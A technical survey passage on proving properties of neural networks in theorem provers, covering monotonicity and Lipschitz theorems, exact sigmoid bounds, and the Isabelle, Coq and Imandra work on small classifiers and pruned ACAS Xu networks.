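The theorems so far concern one hidden layer. A structural theorem about networks of any depth normally needs induction on the number of layers. The simplest example extends the formula for a single non-decreasing neuron from the first section:

*If every weight in a network is at least 0 and every activation function is non-decreasing, then the network is non-decreasing. In other words, if x ≤ x′ in every entry, then N(x) ≤ N(x′) in every entry.*

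1. A network with no layers returns its input, so the claim is trivial.
2. Now suppose that the claim holds for all networks with n layers, and take one with n + 1. In its first layer, multiplying xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ by a non-negative weight preserves the inequality, and so does adding up the products and the bias. The activation function preserves it too, because it is non-decreasing. The first layer's output for x is therefore no larger in any entry than its output for x′.
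3. The remaining n layers receive these two outputs as their inputs. By assumption they preserve the order, so the whole network does.

Step 3 requires the assumption to hold for every pair of inputs, not just the original x and x′. The proof doesn't refer to specific activation functions, so a network can mix ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The theorem still excludes GELU and SiLU, because both decrease over part of their input range.

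Desmartin and colleagues proved a similar theorem in Imandra, but with stronger conditions. Their theorem requires the weights, the biases and the entries of x to be positive. Under these conditions, if x′ is at least as large as x in every entry, the output for x′ is at least as large as the output for x.

Imandra didn't find the proof on its first attempt. It considered six ways to set up an induction and settled on one that removes the first layer and replaces both inputs with that layer's outputs. The proof went through once the users had added two lemmas, which they found by looking at the goals Imandra couldn't finish:

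- If a layer's weights, biases and inputs are positive, its outputs are positive.
- If they are positive and one input is at least as large as another in every entry, the same is true of the layer's outputs.

The second lemma corresponds to step 2 above. We need the first only because the theorem requires a positive input, so the induction has to show that every later layer also gets one. The proof on paper doesn't need the conditions on biases and inputs, and without them we could drop the first lemma.

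Those extra conditions also rule out most interesting network behavior. When weights, biases and inputs are all positive, every weighted sum is positive, so every ReLU neuron is active and a ReLU network is just an affine map. The theorem also doesn't quantify over activation functions, so each new function requires a new proof, though probably an easy one.

When a network does satisfy the conditions of the general theorem, verification requires only two runs of the network. If every input x lies between a lower corner l and an upper corner u, then N(l) ≤ N(x) ≤ N(u), so running the network on l and u gives the exact range of each output. This takes no longer for a sigmoid network than for a ReLU network, and depth affects only the time each run takes.

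The two-neuron example doesn't satisfy the conditions, because its output layer has a weight of −1. The sigmoid version rises and then falls, but the ReLU version never decreases, so a network can be non-decreasing even when the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### A limit on how fast the output can change

Another structural theorem has conditions that almost every network satisfies. For a vector v, let ‖v‖ be its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose that layer k multiplies by a matrix Wₖ that never stretches a vector by more than a factor Cₖ, and that its activation function is Lipschitz with constant Dₖ. Then for a network with m layers,

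‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ C₁D₁ · C₂D₂ · … · CₘDₘ · ‖x − x′‖.

The proof is again by induction on the number of layers. A network with no layers returns its input, so the constant is 1. In a longer network, subtracting the first layer's weighted sums for x and x′ cancels the bias and leaves W₁(x − x′), whose length is at most C₁‖x − x′‖. Applying the activation function multiplies the difference in each entry by at most D₁, so the remaining layers receive vectors at most C₁D₁‖x − x′‖ apart. The induction hypothesis for those layers then bounds the distance between the outputs.

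The constant D is 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.129 for exact GELU. For C we can use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is easy to compute and never too small.

Brucker and Stell prove much of this in Isabelle. Their lemma for a single dense layer gives the constant C·D, with the Frobenius norm for C. Their theorem for a whole network is weaker than the product above, because it only shows that some constant exists. Verification needs a specific number, so a user would still have to combine the layer constants. The theorem also requires all layers to have the same width, which we can arrange by padding the network with zero weights, and to map a chosen set of inputs into itself, which is always true if we choose the set of all vectors. Brucker and Stell prove the condition on the activation function for ReLU, the identity and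 softplus (a smooth function, ln(1 + eˣ)), but not for the sigmoid, tanh or GELU.

With concrete numbers, the theorem can prove robustness. Suppose a network classifies a 28 × 28 image correctly, and the correct digit's score is at least 5 points above every other score. Changing each pixel by at most 0.01 moves the input by at most 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·L·0.28. The classification therefore cannot change if L is below about 12.6. Checking this only requires running the network once and multiplying some norms.

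### How loose the bound becomes

The trouble is that the product is usually far larger than the network's true constant. In the sigmoid version of the two-neuron example, the hidden layer has two weights of 1, so its norm is √2. The output weights 1 and −1 also have norm √2. The theorem gives

√2 · 1/4 · √2 = 1/2,

but the slope of N never exceeds about 0.092 in either direction. The bound is more than five times too large because norms ignore signs, so the calculation misses that the two neurons largely cancel.

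Depth makes this worse. Take a ReLU network with two neurons per layer, in which every layer computes

ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) and ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2).

The weight matrix is a reflection, which preserves all distances, and ReLU never increases them. The true constant is therefore 1, whatever the depth. But the Frobenius norm of each matrix is √2, and these factors multiply. With 100 neurons per layer and weight matrices that also preserve distances, each factor is 10:

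| Layers | Bound with 2 neurons per layer | Bound with 100 neurons per layer | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 | at most 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 10,000 | at most 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 10¹⁰ | at most 1 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 10²⁰ | at most 1 |

With a bound of 10,000, the calculation for the 28 × 28 image would allow changes of only about 0.00001 per pixel, a thousandth of the 0.01 we wanted.

The spectral norm solves this problem. It is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and it is 1 for every matrix in the table. It takes more work to compute, and a formal proof has to justify the computed value. The resulting bound can still be far from the true value because it ignores the biases.

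For example, in a chain of ten sigmoid neurons, each with weight 8, each layer contributes 8 × 1/4 = 2, so the theorem gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This is exactly right if every bias is −4, because an input of 1/2 then gives a weighted sum of 0 and an output of 1/2 again, so every neuron is at the steepest point of its curve. With every bias at 0 instead, the weighted sums from the third neuron onwards are all above 4, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, so the output hardly depends on the input and its slope is below 10⁻¹⁵.

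Both chains have the same weights, so a theorem that uses only weights and largest slopes cannot give a bound below 1,024 for either. CROWN can give them different bounds because its lines depend on the range of each neuron's weighted sum.

The gap is much smaller for a shallow network. One that Brucker and Stell import into Isabelle has nine inputs, three hidden neurons and four outputs. The product of its two Frobenius norms is about 15.2. Both layers are linear, so we can also calculate the true constant, which is about 10.7.

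### Why trained networks rarely satisfy the conditions

That small network also shows the problem with the monotonicity theorem, because 15 of its 39 weights are negative. Training usually starts from random weights of both signs, and nothing in the process favors removing the negative ones. If each weight were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all 39 were non-negative would be about 1 in 550 billion, and networks of practical size have far more weights.

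Most tasks also need negative weights. To recognise an edge in an image, a neuron has to respond to bright pixels on one side and dark pixels on the other. In a network with only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions, making a pixel brighter could never lower any digit's score. Desmartin and colleagues make a similar point about the last layer of an image classifier, where each class has larger weights for some features and smaller ones for others.

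They tried to find a structural theorem that fits such classifiers better. When a convolutional network detects a pattern, a few of the values reaching the last layer are much higher than the rest. They hoped that if class A has larger weights than class B at all of these high values, A always gets the higher score.

This is false without further conditions. If the four values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the weights 1, 0, 0 and 0 give class A a score of 10. The weights 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 give class B a score of 12, even though A has the larger weight on the highest value.

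Desmartin and colleagues found two special cases in which the claim is true. In the first, every value that reaches the last layer is 0 or 1, and Imandra proved this case for vectors of any length. In the second, every weight is 0 or 1 and enough of the values are high. Imandra could prove this case only for vectors of a fixed length, up to eight entries within a 300-second limit. An ordinary trained network meets neither set of conditions, so a developer would have to add a step that rounds the values to 0 or 1, or use a training method that produces 0/1 weights.

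The Lipschitz theorem applies to any network with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or GELU neurons, but the constant is useful only if the norms are small, and ordinary training does little to keep them small.

Structural theorems are therefore most useful when people design a network to meet their conditions. For example, a lender may want a credit score that never falls when an applicant's income or savings rise. The developers can use sigmoid neurons and store each weight as the square of another number, which keeps the weight non-negative throughout training. The monotonicity theorem then guarantees the property for every applicant, and retraining the network doesn't require a new proof. However, the network can only represent non-decreasing functions.

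## Proving a property of one trained network inside a theorem prover

Few trained networks satisfy the conditions of a useful structural theorem. To prove a property of the rest, a theorem prover has to calculate with the network's weights, much as an automatic verifier does. The prover must also justify every step from its definitions and theorems, which makes the result more reliable but the calculation slower.

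### Exact limits for the sigmoid

For a sigmoid network, the proof can follow four steps:

1. Unfold the definitions, so that N(x) becomes a formula containing the weights.
2. Calculate the sums and products with exact fractions.
3. Replace each exponential with a lower and an upper limit, both of which are fractions.
4. Use linear arithmetic to show that these limits imply the property.

A ReLU network needs a case split instead of step 3. The weights cause no difficulty in either kind of network, because every floating-point number is a fraction. But e^(−1/2), which we need for σ(0.5), isn't a fraction, so the prover has to enclose it between two. Its Taylor series is

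e^(−1/2) = 1 − 1/2 + 1/8 − 1/48 + 1/384 − 1/3840 + …

The signs alternate and the terms shrink. Stopping after a positive term therefore gives a number that is too large, and stopping after a negative term gives one that is too small. The first six terms and the first five terms add up to the two limits in

2329/3840 < e^(−1/2) < 233/384.

Since σ(0.5) = 1/(1 + e^(−1/2)), it follows that

384/617 < σ(0.5) < 3840/6169,

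or roughly 0.62236 < σ(0.5) < 0.62247.

This is enough to prove the two-neuron property at x = 0.5. The output is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5), which equals 2σ(0.5) − 1, so it is below 1511/6169. To show that this fraction is less than 1/4, the prover only has to check that 4 × 1511 = 6044 is less than 6169.

Isabelle has a proof method called "approximation" that automates such calculations. For exponents below −1, where the terms of the series may grow at first, it uses identities like e⁻⁴ = (e⁻¹)⁴. It also rounds intermediate results outwards to a chosen number of binary digits, since exact fractions would get longer with every operation. CoqInterval is a similar library for Rocq. Both come with a proof that the limits they compute enclose the true value, so a user can often prove a numerical inequality with a single command. Neither needs special rules for the sigmoid or tanh, because the prover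 can first unfold these into exponentials.

### From one input to a whole region

Both tools also accept intervals in place of numbers. The calculation is then interval propagation that also produces a proof, and it has the same weakness as before. Proving the two-neuron property takes 139 pieces of equal width, or 56 if the prover halves only the pieces where the bound is too loose. CoqInterval can do this selective splitting automatically.

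The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 pieces, and the prover has to evaluate the whole network on every one.

Linear relaxations avoid some of this work. Each of the two tangents used earlier for x between 0 and 1 can be stated as a theorem about the sigmoid and proved from the sigmoid's curvature and a numerical bound like the one for σ(0.5). Step 4 then only has to subtract one line from the other. Each theorem has only one variable, even if the network has thousands of inputs. The remaining work is linear arithmetic with a few inequalities per neuron, although a deep network may still need many splits.

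Even unfolding the definitions can take too much computation, because each neuron's formula contains the formulas of all the neurons in the previous layer. In a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, like those in ACAS Xu, the fully expanded formula for one output contains 50⁶ (about 16 billion) references to first-layer neurons. To avoid this, a prover has to name each neuron's value and calculate it only once. Automatic verifiers do this routinely, but a prover's general-purpose simplifier may not.

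### Brucker and Stell's networks in Isabelle

The Isabelle library described in the previous section began as a prototype. In *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*, Brucker and Stell (2023) used the prototype to import networks trained in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and demonstrated it on a network that recognises digits on a dot-matrix display.

The 2025 version models a network either as a directed graph, with neurons as nodes and weights on the edges, or as a sequence of layers, as in TensorFlow. The layer model has two variants. One stores weights in lists, which Isabelle can execute efficiently. The other uses vectors and matrices, which suit general theorems such as the one about Lipschitz constants. Brucker and Stell prove that the two variants compute the same outputs, and they recommend lists for verifying a particular network.

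A single command imports a network into Isabelle from TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow. It reads one file with the structure and another with the weights, creates the definitions and proves that they meet the model's requirements. Each weight becomes a fraction. No theorem guarantees that the imported network matches the files, so users compare its outputs with TensorFlow's on test inputs. The outputs can't match exactly, because Isabelle uses real numbers and TensorFlow uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. In one example, Brucker and Stell prove that the outputs agree to within 0.001.

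That example is the small network from the previous section, which has two linear layers and assigns 3 × 3 images to four compass directions. The theorems about its classifications cover four specific images, so they amount to four test cases checked with exact arithmetic.

The second example goes further. This network looks for a line in a 2 × 2 image whose pixels range from 0 (white) to 1 (black). It has four inputs, 16 hidden neurons that use the unit step, and three outputs. Brucker and Stell prove that all the outputs depend on the single number

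y = 2·(x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀).

If we assume that the pixels are numbered row by row from x₃ to x₀, their formula amounts to this rule:

| Value of y | Classification |
|---|---|
| 5 < y ≤ 7 or 23 < y ≤ 25 | horizontal line |
| 9 < y ≤ 11 or 19 < y ≤ 21 | vertical line |
| anything else | no line |

For example, a black top row gives y = 6, and a black left column gives y = 10. Every input therefore gets exactly one classification, which Brucker and Stell also prove.

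They then prove robustness for whole regions of inputs. If both top pixels are between 0.96 and 1 and both bottom pixels are between 0 and 0.04, the network always reports a horizontal line, because y then lies between 5.76 and 6.96. If the bottom pixels could go up to 0.05, y could reach 7.2 and the theorem would be false.

The formula also shows that the network can misclassify a blank image. If all four pixels have the same light grey value of 0.2, then y = 6, and the network reports a horizontal line. Brucker and Stell note that the network is not very robust, although it classifies all the clean black lines correctly.

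This is a proper verification result, but the problem is unusually easy. All the hidden neurons depend on the same weighted sum of the four inputs, so the proof only has to consider a single number. In most trained networks, each neuron has a different weighted sum and no such formula exists.

Neither example contains an exponential, but the library has the parts for a proof about a sigmoid network, including a command that tries Isabelle's approximation method with a precision of 15, 30, 60 and then 120 binary digits. Stell's doctoral thesis, announced in *Congratulations to Amy on passing her PhD viva!* (2025), presents the verification approach in more detail, and Brucker and Stell refer readers to it for further examples.

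### A Coq model for piecewise linear networks

In *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023) convert a whole network into one piecewise linear function, aiming to prove properties of it with lra, a tactic for linear real arithmetic. They use the Rocq prover, then called Coq.

They store a piecewise linear function as a list of pieces, each with a matrix M, a vector b and a polyhedron on which the function equals Mx + b. The inequalities that define a polyhedron are always non-strict, because this suits linear programming. Neighbouring pieces therefore overlap at their edges, and the user has to prove that they agree there. ReLU has one piece for x ≤ 0 and another for x ≥ 0, and both give 0 at x = 0. The unit step has a jump, so its pieces can't agree. The model therefore excludes it, and Brucker and Stell's line detector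 would not fit.

The conversion uses two operations:

- **Concatenation** puts functions side by side to form a layer. It combines every piece of one with every piece of the other, so a layer of n ReLUs has 2ⁿ pieces.
- **Composition** feeds the output of one function g into another function f. Suppose a piece of g computes Mx + b and a piece of f requires c·y ≤ d. The combined piece then requires (cᵀM)·x ≤ d − c·b, which is again a linear inequality in x.

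Aleksandrov and Völlinger prove in Coq that both operations are correct and that the converted function equals the network wherever the function is defined. To use this result on a set of inputs, the user has to prove separately that the function is defined on all of them.

The conversion doesn't remove empty pieces, so for the ReLU version of the two-neuron example it produces all four activation patterns from the earlier table, including the impossible one. The lra tactic could then prove N(x) ≤ 1 with one small proof per piece. For one piece, it would show that 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y = x imply y ≤ 1.

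The conversion wouldn't work for a network of practical size because it writes out every piece before the proof starts, and one layer of 50 ReLUs already has 2⁵⁰ pieces, or about 10¹⁵. Reluplex avoids most of them.

The Coq model can express a network with a sigmoid layer, since a layer can contain any function on real vectors. But the conversion fails when it reaches such a layer, so the planned proof automation would not work for that network.

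Aleksandrov and Völlinger don't verify a trained network. Their sample network has two ReLU neurons with hand-chosen weights, and they leave the connection to lra for future work. They mention a program for importing ONNX files, whose core has been verified in Coq. This program would remove much of the need to compare each imported network with the original.

### CheckINN on small images

Desmartin and colleagues ran more ambitious experiments with CheckINN, their library for Imandra. The first involved a small convolutional network that sorts 9 × 9 images into happy and sad faces. They chose one image of each kind and asked Imandra about four versions of robustness:

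| Claim about all images close to the original | Happy face | Sad face |
|---|---|---|
| The correct class has the highest score | refuted, 96 s | refuted, 89 s |
| The outputs change by at most 1 | proved, 107 s | proved, 108 s |
| The outputs change by at most twice as much as the input | proved, 111 s | proved, 117 s |
| The correct class scores at least 1 | refuted, 90 s | proved, 89 s |

The answer depends on the definition. For the sad face, the correct class always scores at least 1, but another class can still score higher.

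Each of the eight answers needed one command, which runs a tactic called "blast". The tactic turns the problem into one for a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a formula made of true/false variables can be satisfied. Because blast doesn't support real numbers, Desmartin and colleagues had to convert all the weights to integers. Using only integers also rules out any useful version of the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1.

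The problems may also have been smaller than they appear. The sample code measures distance by the number of pixels that differ, the experiments allow a distance of 1, and the paper suggests restricting pixels to 0 or 1. If the experiments used all three settings, each problem covered only 82 images, and running the network on all of them would have solved it.

### Pruned ACAS Xu networks

The blast tactic could not handle ACAS Xu, even with integer weights, so Desmartin and colleagues switched to Imandra's general proof search. They also simplified the networks by pruning, replacing the 90% of weights closest to zero with zero. Some of the pruned networks had integer weights and others kept real ones.

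Imandra then needed only two facts about ReLU, that it equals x when x ≥ 0 and that it equals 0 when x ≤ 0. Imandra was also set not to unfold the definition of ReLU, because that would have immediately created two cases for every neuron. Its simplifier expands a calculation only when the result is needed and shares repeated parts of a formula, which avoids the billions of copies described earlier.

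*Neural Networks in Imandra* (Desmartin, Passmore and Komendantskaya, 2022) reports that successful verification depended heavily on how the library stored matrices. When it stored them as lists, Imandra could not verify even the pruned networks, because it had to unfold several steps of recursion to read a single entry. Many queries finished when the library stored matrices as functions from a row and column to a value, but none of those queries finished when it stored them as records.

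The next table compares the full networks with the pruned networks that kept real weights. "SAT" normally means a counterexample exists, and "UNSAT" means the property holds.

| Property | Pruned: SAT / UNSAT / timeout | Full, with Reluplex: SAT / UNSAT / timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 0 / 24 | 0 / 41 / 4 |
| 2 | 7 / 2 / 26 | 35 / 1 / 4 |
| 3 | 39 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 42 / 0 |
| 4 | 36 / 0 / 5 | 0 / 42 / 0 |
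| 5 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 6 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 7 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| 8 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 9 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 10 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |

The Reluplex figures for properties 3 and 4 come from Katz and colleagues. The CheckINN paper gives different figures, apparently by mistake. Its entry for property 3 repeats the one for property 2, and its entry for property 4 lists 32 networks instead of 42.

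If the results are taken at face value, the pruned networks often differ from the full ones in which properties they satisfy. Twenty pruned networks violate property 1, but at most four full networks do. Properties 5, 6 and 9 hold for the full network but fail for the pruned one.

However, the labels may not mean the same thing in both columns. Desmartin and colleagues write that they verified properties of some pruned networks, yet only three of their results with real weights are "UNSAT". Perhaps "SAT" in their column means that the network satisfies the property. The two columns would then mostly agree, but property 2 would hold for seven pruned networks, although it can hold for at most five of the full ones. Property 10 would also fail for the pruned network and hold for the full one.

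So pruning changed some verdicts whichever way the results are read, and a proof about a pruned network doesn't establish the same property for the original. Rounding the weights to integers causes the same problem. For property 10, the pruned network gave "SAT" with integer weights and "UNSAT" with real weights. The proofs would be useful if the aircraft used the pruned networks, but someone would first have to check that these networks still give good advice.

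The time limit is also unclear. It is five minutes in the main text but five hours in the caption of the results table. One query with real weights took 637 seconds, so the five-minute limit can't have applied to every query. The text mentions five minutes while discussing networks with integer weights, and the reported times for those networks are consistent with that limit. Most likely, the runs with integer weights and those with real weights had different limits.

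Desmartin and colleagues conclude that real weights don't substantially increase running times, but their figures don't really support this. For property 4, the average time per solved query rose from about 90 seconds with integer weights to about 600 seconds with real weights. Some of the increase may come from a longer time limit, which would have let harder queries finish.

### Approximating the exponential by recursion

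All the ACAS Xu networks use ReLU. Desmartin and colleagues suggest approximating other activation functions with recursive functions defined in Imandra, for example through Cauchy sequences. They leave this to future work and say that CheckINN does not yet extend the state of the art in this respect.

A Cauchy sequence is a sequence of numbers that eventually stay as close to each other as we like. Every real number is the limit of such a sequence of fractions. For the exponential, a short recursive function can calculate

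Eₙ(x) = 1 + x + x²/2! + … + xⁿ/n!

for any n. Imandra accepts a function only if it can prove that the function terminates, so it can accept Eₙ but not a function that adds up the entire infinite series. A theorem would therefore be about a network Nₙ that uses Eₙ in place of the exponential.

Such a theorem can mislead without an error bound. With n = 2, the output of the two-neuron network never rises above 0.236, so we could prove N₂(x) ≤ 0.24, but the real network reaches 0.2449. The Taylor versions of activation functions in Brucker and Stell's library carry the same risk. TensorFlow doesn't have these versions, so a user has to substitute them for the real functions, and the definitions don't include a bound on the difference.

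To prove something about the real network, we need to know how far Eₙ can be from the exponential and how much of that error reaches the output. For x between −2 and 2, the difference between Eₙ(x) and eˣ is at most

e²·2ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!

For n = 9 this is about 0.0021. The sigmoid is 1/(1 + t) with t = e⁻ˣ, and for positive t it never changes by more than t does. Each of the two neurons is therefore off by at most 0.0021, and the output by at most 0.0042. If Imandra can prove N₉(x) ≤ 0.2458, then N(x) ≤ 1/4.

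Multiplying out the denominators in N₉(x) ≤ 0.2458 leaves a polynomial inequality of degree 18 in one variable, and Imandra has procedures for polynomials. But the degree grows quickly with depth. In a chain of three sigmoid neurons, substituting each approximation into the next raises the degree to 9³ = 729. Large weights also make the errors grow from layer to layer, so n has to be larger.

A practical version would have to replace each neuron's output with an interval or a pair of bounding lines before processing the next layer. That would largely recreate what Isabelle's approximation method and CoqInterval already do. Isabelle and Rocq define the exponential exactly, so the final theorem can be about the actual network.

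### What these proofs cost

The published examples are small, and the ones in Isabelle and Coq come without running times:

| Prover | Network | Activation function | What the proofs cover | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | 9 inputs, 3 hidden neurons, 4 outputs | identity | four images | not given |
| Isabelle | 4 inputs, 16 hidden neurons, 3 outputs | unit step | regions of inputs | not given |
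| Coq | 2 hidden neurons | ReLU | the conversion only | not given |
| Imandra | small convolutional network, integer weights | no curved function | two images and their neighbours | 89 to 117 s per query |
| Imandra | ACAS Xu with 10% of the weights, real values | ReLU | 108 of 167 queries settled | about 7.6 minutes per settled query |

None of these networks has a sigmoid, tanh or GELU neuron, whereas automatic verifiers have proved robustness for GELU networks with four layers of 500 neurons.

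Much of the human effort goes into building the libraries. The documentation of Brucker and Stell's library is 118 pages long without the proofs, and the work was the subject of a doctoral thesis. Once such a library exists, importing another network takes a few commands.

Some of the effort also goes into details that have little to do with neural networks. When Desmartin and colleagues moved from integer to real weights, their matrix type forced the numbers of rows and columns to become real numbers too. Imandra could then no longer prove that a loop over the rows would end. They had to define a function that rounds real numbers down to integers and prove several lemmas about it before Imandra accepted the code.

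Users can also trade some reliability for speed. Isabelle can compile definitions into an ordinary program and run it, which is much faster than deriving every arithmetic step in the logic. Brucker and Stell switch to this mode in their examples when they import a network. The correctness of the result then depends on Isabelle's code generator and the compiler as well as on the small core that normally checks every proof.
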